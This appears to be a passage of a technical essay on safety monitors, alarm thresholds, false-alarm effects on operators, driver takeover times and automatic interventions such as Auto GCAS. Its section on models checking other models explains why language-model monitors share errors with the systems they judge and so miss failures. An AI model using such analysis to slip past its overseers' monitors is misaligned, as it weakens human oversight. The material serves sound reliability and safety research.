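In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee showed how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Independence would give only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

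For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard and each version has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, while no version fails on the rest. One version then fails on 0.1% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 1 input in 10,000 (1% × 10% × 10%), compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent across all inputs. If one version monitors the other, it misses up to 10% of the other's failures, although it fails on only 0.1% of inputs overall.

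Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method *A* or *B* has its own pattern of hard inputs, so the variance becomes a covariance:

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for the monitor are easy for the system, and the two then fail together less often than independent programs would. This is a reason to give the monitor a different method or a different task, instead of a copy of the system's task.

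### A monitor with a simpler task

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, follows this approach. It has three parts:

- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify;
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified;
- a monitor that hands control to the simple controller while it can still keep the system safe.

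Suppose a neural network flies a drone towards a wall, and the simple controller can only brake. The monitor checks the speed and the distance to the wall. It has to switch once the distance falls to

*d* = *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / 2*b*,

where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes act, *a* the drone's greatest acceleration and *b* its braking. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and with *a* and *b* both 5 metres per second squared, the limit is 16.5 metres. The stopping distance alone is 10 metres. The rest allows for the delay, during which the network might do the worst possible thing and accelerate at full power.

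Engineers can verify this rule without knowing how the network works. ASTM International's standard F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, includes the same idea under the name run-time assurance. It describes how a safety monitor and a recovery function can keep an aircraft within limits when one of the aircraft's functions is too complex for conventional verification.

The monitor can be simple here because it only has to recognize a boundary, while the network has to find a good route. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026) gives a statistical reason why recognizing a problem can take much less work than solving it. The number of independent observations needed to reach a given miss rate grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that rate. If three observations bring the miss rate down to 1 in 1,000, six can bring it down to 1 in a million. This doesn't hold for observations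 that share a source of error, such as six photographs taken through the same dirty lens, because they aren't independent.

In some other cases, a monitor cannot be much simpler than the system it judges. The rule for stopping a car before it hits a pedestrian is still short, but applying it requires locating the pedestrian. If the only source of that information is the neural network that also steers the car, the rule depends on that network. A medical diagnosis or a legal summary may have no measurable boundary, so checking it can take as much knowledge as producing it. A simple controller also needs a safe action to take. A drone near a wall can usually brake safely, but an airliner cannot stop in the air.

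### What the monitor has to see

Even a perfectly designed monitor fails if it never receives the information it needs. Qian's coupling lemma formalizes this for a monitor that receives only a coarsened view of each case, such as a photograph reduced in size. The lemma states that if a group of safe cases and a group of fatal cases look alike in that view, the monitor lets through the same share of each.

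Suppose the turbine-blade software shrinks each photograph until hairline cracks disappear, and the monitor receives the small version. Of 1,000 blades that look alike, 990 are sound and 10 have a hairline crack. These are the average results of three possible rules:

| Monitor's rule | Sound blades passed | Cracked blades passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every blade | 990 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| Pass those in the brighter half of the photographs | 495 (50%) | 5 (50%) |
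| Send every blade to a mechanic | 0 | 0 |

No rule that uses just the small photographs can pass 90% of the sound blades and only 10% of the cracked ones. Small photographs of the two groups have the same distribution, so the monitor's decisions do too. A monitor that received the original photographs could pass all 990 sound blades and stop the 10 cracked ones.

Qian then adds costs. Let *q* be the share of blades the monitor passes and λ the share that are cracked. Passing a sound blade gains *g*, passing a cracked one loses *L*, and sending any blade to a mechanic costs *p*. The average result per blade is

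*q*[(1 − λ)*g* − λ*L*] − (1 − *q*)*p*.

With *g* and *p* both 1 and λ at 1%, the best policy is to pass every blade if *L* is below 199 and to inspect every blade if it is above. A monitor that sorts the blades by their small photographs therefore adds no value. Knowing that exactly 1% are cracked does not help either, because it does not show which ones.

In practice the two groups may differ slightly. The share of safe cases the monitor passes can then exceed the share of fatal cases it misses by at most the total variation distance between the two sets of views, which measures how much their distributions differ. If 5% of the hairline cracks leave a visible trace in the small photograph and sound blades never do, the monitor can catch those 5% while passing every sound blade, but it can't achieve a gap larger than 5 percentage points.

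The lemma requires few assumptions, but Qian's conclusions about cost also require that cases arrive independently, that someone has set an upper limit on the share of fatal cases, and that the mixture is the worst one within that limit. Average results can differ from this worst case. Qian cites earlier work in which a monitor that shared the system's internal features did better on average than a separate one. Shared features may help the monitor catch ordinary errors but still hide the rare fatal ones.

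The lemma also does not apply to a monitor that receives the full photograph but is too simple a model to use it. More data or a better model can help that monitor. If the small photographs no longer show the crack, just as the three-class network's features no longer distinguished cats from dogs, only a different view of the blade can help.

### Models that check other models

When a language model judges its own answer, the monitor has the same training data and features as the system it monitors, and often misreads the question in the same way. Repeated answers and an agent's review of its own finished work are therefore not independent checks.

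A monitor that uses a different model shares fewer errors with the model it judges, but often more than you would expect from models with different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

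In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Replacing a monitor with a more capable one may therefore improve accuracy but make the monitor's errors more like those of the system it judges.

A monitor can miss many more errors if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions and gets 100 wrong, and a second model acts as the monitor, signaling whenever its answer differs. If the monitor is also wrong on 40 of those 100 questions and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, it misses 24 errors. If it were wrong on a random 10% of questions and picked its wrong options at random, it would miss about 3.

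Language models have also revived N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that they have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's formula is a reason for caution when all the versions come from one model, rather than from people with different educations, like the students in the 1986 experiment. If that model's programs always fail on an input, the input has a θ of 1, and generating another hundred versions would not help.

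External checks usually share much less with the model. A compiler can reject an invalid program, a calculator can repeat a sum, and a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof. But such a check covers only what someone has specified, and the specification can reintroduce the shared error. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders above $100, and a model misreads this as $100 or more. If the model writes both the program and its tests, the program will discount an order of exactly $100 and still pass. A person who works out the expected price from the shop's rule would find the error.

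Where no external check exists, an engineer can choose a second model as the monitor based on how many of the first model's errors it catches. Of 100 wrong answers from the first model, one candidate might catch 40 and another 65. The candidate that catches 65 could be the better monitor even if it is less accurate overall, provided the operator can handle its extra false alarms.

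## Choosing when the monitor should speak

Because raising a monitor's threshold trades false alarms for misses, the engineer has to decide how much each is worth avoiding. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that the system has crossed its limit. If a miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, silence costs *pM* on average and a signal costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The signal is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

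If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor should signal whenever the probability of crossing a competence limit is above 1%. The harm from a false alarm includes the effects of the operator's response, such as abandoning a landing or removing a healthy unit. The probability also depends on the base rate, because the same sensor reading makes a crossing less likely when crossings are rare.

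### Why most alarms can be false

Let *h* be the hit rate (the share of crossings the monitor catches), *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of normal hours in which it signals) and *b* the base rate. In a random hour, the probability of a true alarm is *bh* and that of a false one is (1 − *b*)*f*. The probability that an alarm is true is therefore

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Consider a monitor that catches 99% of crossings and signals in 1% of normal hours, in a system that crosses its limit once in 10,000 hours. A million hours would give these averages:

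| | Hours | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit crossed | 100 | 99 |
| Limit not crossed | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only about 1 alarm in 100 is true. A pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year would get ten false alarms a year and one true alarm a decade.

Catching every crossing would barely change this. For half the alarms to be true, *f* must equal *bh*/(1 − *b*). That is 0.0099%, or one false alarm in about 10,100 normal hours, a hundredth of the original rate.

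*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applies this reasoning to warnings in cars. Collisions are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the system is sensitive and has a low false-alarm rate. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about automated detectors with very strict thresholds.

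A higher threshold can make half the alarms true, but the monitor then catches only 81% of crossings, assuming the scores for normal hours and for crossings follow normal distributions with the same spread. Per million hours, it gives about 81 false alarms and misses about 19 crossings, compared with 9,999 false alarms and 1 miss at the lower threshold. The lower threshold is still better if a miss does more than about 550 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it might if it led to a fatal accident.

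This comparison assumes that the operator responds to every alarm. An operator who acted on fewer than 82% of the true alarms at the lower threshold would stop fewer crossings than one who acted on all the alarms at the higher threshold.

### When to refer a case to a person

For a classifier that can abstain, Chow's rule, published in 1970, sets the confidence below which it should refer a case to a person. Let a wrong answer cost *w*, a correct one *k* and a referral *r*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, giving it costs *pk* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Referral is cheaper when *r* is less than that, which means

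*p* < (*w* − *r*) / (*w* − *k*).

Suppose a correct label for a turbine blade costs $10 in processing, a wrong one costs $2,010 and an inspection by a mechanic costs $110. The confidence threshold for giving a label is then 1,900/2,000, or 95%. At 93% confidence, a label would cost $150 on average, more than an inspection, so the system should refer the blade to a mechanic. At 98%, the average would be $50, so the system should give the label.

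If a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and a referral a loss of *r*, the probability threshold for answering is 1 − *r*, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *r* = 0.2 to show that the system only needs to determine whether the probability of a correct answer is above 80%. It doesn't need a precise probability for every case, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

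Errors in the estimated probabilities matter near the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If labels given with 97% confidence are right only 90% of the time, each one costs $210 on average, almost twice as much as an inspection.

The costs may also differ between labels. Wrongly calling a sound blade cracked might cost only $510, because a mechanic would discover the mistake before scrapping the blade. The threshold for "cracked" would then be 400/500, or 80%, while the threshold for "sound" would stay at 95%. If mechanics misjudge 2% of the blades they inspect, each referral costs another $40 on average, which lowers the 95% threshold to 93%.

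### How people respond to frequent false alarms

People who have experienced many false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they responded to roughly half the alarms when half were true. The rest responded to all or none of the alarms.

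Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when the operator cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who acts on a random 30% of them makes the right decision 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A person who ignores every alarm is right 70% of the time. But if missing a true alarm is much worse than acting on a false one, the best strategy may be to act on every alarm.

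*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested a wider range of alarm reliability in four experiments with 256 people. In one experiment, 56 students supervised a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. The alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The experimenters varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were faulty.

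In the second half of the session, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when at least 70% were true. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. The scoring encouraged students to ignore unreliable alarms, because a needless response lost as many points as a miss.

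In another of the experiments, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check each one against the underlying data. The effort a check took did not affect this benefit, but having an additional task did.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that the effect also occurs at work. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, researchers filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the general ward, only 1.0% of alarms about a patient's condition needed action. The estimated response time when no clinician was in the room rose with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

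| Needless alarms in two hours | Estimated response time on the ward |
|---|---|
| 0–29 | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

Nurses also judged which alarms were urgent. In a later study, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, reported in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*).

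### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Researchers distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (turning to other work while the monitor is silent). In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. They had 32 students follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures.

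Each student completed 80 trials, 40 of which included a failure. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

| Aid | Time to report a failure | Time to respond to a true alarm | Sensitivity to failures (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | – | 3.03 |
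| Perfect alarm | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The *d′* figures are for the students and their aid together, and higher is better. False alarms slowed responses to true alarms, apparently because students checked the gauge before acting. False alarms also reduced reliance. Students with many false alarms followed the target less accurately than those with the perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent. Misses reduced reliance too, but did not slow responses when an alarm sounded.

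The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can make an aid worse than no aid. It is weaker evidence that misses are less harmful, because the students knew which kind of error to expect and could always see the gauge. They caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed. An operator whose system fails once in 10,000 hours is unlikely to watch it that closely.

### False alarms that people understand

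The reason for false alarms can matter as much as their number. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 drivers in a simulator, 16 with no warning system and 16 with an accurate one. The other two groups each had a system in which only 5 of 17 alarms signalled a real danger. For one group, each unneeded alarm accompanied something visible, such as a vehicle straying into the driver's lane. For the other, the false alarms seemed random.

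Drivers braked at 82% of the understandable alarms but only 35% of the random ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust at 3.8 for the system with understandable alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the system with random alarms. Drivers who had received understandable alarms also braked more often than any other group in most of the later dangerous situations, but the differences were not significant in the last and most sudden one.

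The drive lasted only 27 minutes, so it cannot show whether drivers would tolerate such alarms for months. Because these drivers braked more readily, they also slowed down for events that needed no response. Alarms that seem random, such as false terrain warnings long after GPS spoofing, are likely to damage trust more.

Experienced operators can tolerate false alarms if they have other information. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 real-world alerts that aircraft were getting too close. Of these, 47% were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert, so they were not depending on it to discover the problem. Results from driving studies are also mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*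 cites simulator experiments in which drivers' compliance with warnings was similar at different false-alarm rates.

### Ways to ease the trade-off

A graded alarm uses several thresholds and tells the operator how likely a problem is. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, compared three versions with 44 students in the simulated chemical plant. Each version gave 68 alerts per 100 containers:

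| Version | Alert | Share true | Average responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two grades | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The graded versions reduced needless repairs but did not significantly reduce misses. With three grades, students ignored almost every yellow alert, although about six of the 34 concerned a faulty container. They may have treated yellow as normal, in which case a single threshold at the amber level might have worked as well. In four experiments with a cockpit traffic display, Colcombe also found that graded alerts did not make up for the harm a low threshold did to other tasks.

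Another option is to wait for a second signal. Suppose two monitors each catch 99% of crossings and signal in 1% of normal hours, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to signal catches 98% of crossings and reduces the false-alarm rate to 0.01%, so about half the alarms are true. But if a tenth of each monitor's false alarms have a cause that sets off both, only about 8% of the joint alarms are true. Waiting also leaves less time to respond. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this tradeoff for collision warnings, where an earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more likely to prove unnecessary.

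The threshold can also change with the phase of operation. Suppose approach and landing take up 10% of flying hours but account for 90% of limit crossings. With the original monitor, about 8% of alarms would be true during approach and landing, and about 0.1% during the rest of the flight. Silencing the monitor during the rest of the flight would remove 90% of the false alarms but miss 10% of crossings. Raising the threshold during that time instead would be a compromise.

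The US transport department's Volpe Center describes a system that could delay a car's collision alarm while the driver is watching the vehicle ahead. It might also silence the alarm when the driver intends to overtake and the next lane is clear. Such a system can fail if it misjudges the situation, for example when the driver is looking at the vehicle ahead but has not noticed it braking. The 60-knot rule on Air France 447 failed in a similar way, by treating a stalled aircraft as if it were on the ground.

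Better sensors can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. In the earlier example with normal distributions, reducing the random variation in the scores by 23% would make half the alarms true while still catching 99% of crossings. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the benefit could be smaller.

Adding a sensor can also create new false alarms if the software combines the data badly. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system that combines radar with the positions aircraft broadcast. Experts judged 313 of them false. In 258 cases, the software had failed to merge the two sources and treated duplicate tracks as separate aircraft, so it could warn that an aircraft was in conflict with itself. Of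 26 controllers who answered a survey, seven said they usually just suppressed the false alerts.

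## Warning the operator in time and in usable form

A well-chosen threshold makes an alarm worth acting on, but the operator also needs time to act. Six delays have to fit between the first detectable sign of trouble and the last moment at which an action can still prevent harm:

*t*_detect + *t*_alert + *t*_notice + *t*_understand + *t*_decide + *t*_act ≤ *t*_available

Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h towards a broken-down lorry, and its sensors first pick up the lorry at 250 metres. Braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 69 metres, so the driver has to be braking by then. The car covers the other 181 metres in 5.4 seconds, which might be used like this:

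| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| The car confirms the obstacle | 0.5 s |
| The warning starts | 0.2 s |
| The driver notices it | 0.6 s |
| The driver understands what is ahead | 0.9 s |
| The driver decides to brake and not to steer | 0.5 s |
| The driver's foot reaches the brake | 0.7 s |
| Spare | 2.0 s |

If fog cuts the detection distance to 150 metres, only 2.4 seconds are available, so the same driver brakes a second too late and hits the lorry at about 83 km/h. Delays inside the monitor also reduce the available time. Adding one second of persistence time to reduce false alarms would use half the spare time even in clear weather.

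On a satellite-guided approach to 200 feet, the 6-second time to alert covers only the first two delays. Suppose the vertical error reaches the 35-metre alert limit when the instruments show 300 feet (91 metres), but the aircraft is actually at 56 metres. It descends 22 metres in the 6 seconds before the alert and another 15 if the crew take 4 seconds to respond. If it sinks a further 10 metres before it starts to climb, it clears level ground by about 10 metres. If the crew took 7 seconds to respond, it would hit the ground. If the error appeared at 200 feet, even the quicker crew would have too little height to rely on the alert, and would depend on seeing the runway or on another instrument, such as the radio altimeter.

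### How quickly drivers take over

The table allows the driver 2.7 seconds. This is close to the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, calculated from 129 studies. The studies provided 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The standard deviation of these averages, 1.45 seconds, measures differences between experimental conditions, so it understates how much individual drivers differ.

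The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. People take longer when they have longer, because they check the mirrors or adjust the seat first. A slow takeover is therefore not always a sign of a slow driver. Comparisons within studies show what else matters:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
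| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal each rest on five or fewer studies. The overall average should also be treated with caution, because people take over faster with practice and most of the experiments had them do it more than once. A driver who gets a first request after months of uneventful trips will probably be slower than that average.

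Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget. Crashes come from the slowest responses, and the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. In the clear-weather example, the driver has 4.7 seconds after the warning starts, so about 7% of drivers would brake too late. Giving 999 drivers in 1,000 enough time would require about 10 seconds, so the car would have to detect the lorry from about 430 metres away.

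Nearly all of these studies used simulators. In a newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from four vehicle manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers. Those drivers were probably test drivers watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly a customer watching a film would take over.

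The result also depends on how researchers define taking over. Some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others at the first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues use the second definition. They cite two studies in which the time to get hands and feet ready barely changed between situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A car that returns control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel may therefore return it to a driver who does not yet know what is ahead.

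A driver who makes a deliberate input may still not have regained control. A frightened driver can brake hard within a second and lose control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after the automation handed over.

Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a given driver will need to take over in a given situation, then add a buffer. In ten studies that recommended a time budget, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budget left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. That average is only a rough guide, because the recommendations ranged from 7 to 15 seconds and used different criteria. Liang and colleagues also expect very long budgets to make takeovers worse, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request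 for a false alarm. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how takeovers change across the full range of budgets, and older drivers in one study they cite preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### Ten seconds in the regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes the time budget a legal requirement for automated lane keeping. These systems are Level 3 automation, which lets the driver look away from the road but requires them to take over on request. At Level 2, the driver has to supervise all the time. The 2023 version allows speeds of up to 130 km/h.

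The request to take over is called a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or sudden bad weather, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The car then keeps driving and must make the warning more insistent within 4 seconds. No sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brings it to a stop with a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared.

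At 60 km/h, the car covers 167 metres in those 10 seconds and another 35 while it stops. At 130 km/h, the figures are 361 and 163 metres, so the warning for a planned event must come more than half a kilometre ahead unless the car slows down in the meantime.

Two exceptions cover cases where ten seconds are not available. After a severe failure, the car may start the stopping manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself, so in the earlier example with the lorry, it could not only warn the driver.

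The regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. The car must have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movement, each within the last 30 seconds. If it has not, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 more seconds it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore sleep for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. This is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself during that time.

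Few customers have used any of this. *Autonomous Driving*, from heise online, reports that only BMW and Mercedes offered a Level 3 system in early 2026, and that Mercedes had already decided to leave it out of the revised S-Class. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW planned to drop its €6,000 version when it updated the 7 Series at the end of April. BMW cited limited customer benefit and weak demand. Both companies turned to more advanced Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road. The regulation remains in use, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, still gives it as the standard for approving such cars in Britain.

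The failure was commercial, but the competence limits contributed to it. S&P Global (2026) describes systems that regularly switched themselves off and, for most of their time on sale, worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Even if a car detects its limits correctly and gives ample notice, its owner may find that it reaches them too often to be worth the price.

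### When the machine has to act

Some emergencies leave no time for a person to respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. A recorded voice called "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. All five warnings were correct, but they could have no effect because the only person who could act on them was unconscious.

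The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder.

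Waiting until the last moment looks reckless, but fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. Take an F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second. If rolling upright takes one second, the aircraft loses 100 metres in that time. The pull-up then follows a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / ((*n* − 1)*g*) = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres,

where *n* is the load factor, and costs another *r*(1 − cos 30°), or about 137 metres. The automatic recovery can therefore start about 240 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A warning that gave the pilot 3 seconds to respond would have to sound 300 metres higher, at about 540 metres. A pilot who meant to pull out at 400 metres would hear that warning on every dive, whereas the automatic system would stay out of the way.

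*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why preventing nuisance warnings had a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. That order makes sense if pilots are likely to override or switch off a system that interrupts them, because it then can't protect them. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive". The recovery path should come close to the safety buffer above the ground without entering it. A gentler recovery would have to begin earlier, so it would interrupt more intentional manoeuvres.

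The record is good, although the published counts differ. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* (undated) credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably from an earlier date, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Such crashes killed two more pilots in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun to fit the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of them. None of these accounts gives the number of needless interventions, so they do not show how well the designers met their first priority. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic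 ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system.

Auto GCAS can wait this long because a hard pull away from the ground is nearly always right for a fighter about to hit it. The system needs only the aircraft's position, its performance and a map. A decision aid that has to work out what is wrong with an aircraft cannot take over with the same certainty, so it has to show the pilot how far to trust its diagnosis.

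### Showing changes in confidence

Ice on an aircraft's wing and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, which can make a tail stall worse. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

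Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. The changing figure at least partly separated good diagnoses from bad ones, which a fixed overall figure cannot do. The experiment used a simulated aid whose confidence was informative, so a display driven by an overconfident network might have the opposite effect.

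A driver can benefit from a much cruder signal. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) had people do other tasks in a simulated car that drove itself. Only one group saw a symbol whenever the automation was uncertain. Every driver experienced both a more and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision. They also understood better that the system could fail, yet they trusted it more.

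*Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports the opposite effect on trust. In the study, 59 Swedish drivers rode in a simulated car through snow. Those who could see a continuous display of the car's ability to cope trusted the car less than the others did. They also took control faster when they had to, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. Drivers responded better in both experiments, so their response is a better measure of whether such a display works than a rise in trust.

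This kind of display also reduces the time the operator needs after the alarm, because they can start working out what is wrong before it sounds. A driver who has watched the car's confidence fall for 20 seconds as the snow thickened already knows why the car is handing over control. The display can't help when confidence drops suddenly, for instance when a sensor fails.

### What the message should contain

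"System unsure" tells operators to pay attention but leaves them to find the cause. On Air France 447, the crew got a list of consequences without being told that the airspeed readings were at fault. Boeing's "AOA FAIL" message names the failed measurement and the side it is on. Here are three messages that a car might show when dirt covers its front camera:

| Message | What the driver still has to work out |
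|---|---|
| System unsure | What is wrong, what the car can still do, and what to do about it |
| Front camera blocked | What the car can still do, and what to do about it |
| Steer now. Front camera blocked. Emergency braking still works. | Whether the message is right |

The third message is the most useful, but reading its nine words at four words a second takes more than two seconds, nearly as long as an average takeover. In an urgent case, the first two words and a sound have to be enough, and the rest can follow once the driver is steering.

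Making a message more specific also adds a way for it to be wrong. After the 2015 incident near Perth, investigators found that the crew had ignored a real stall warning because their procedure pointed to the wrong sensors. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, measured the effect of such errors with an earlier version of the icing task. Nine pilots flew without an aid, nine had a status display that identified the problem, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Compared with pilots who had no aid, those with either display did better when its information was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information did the most harm on the command display.

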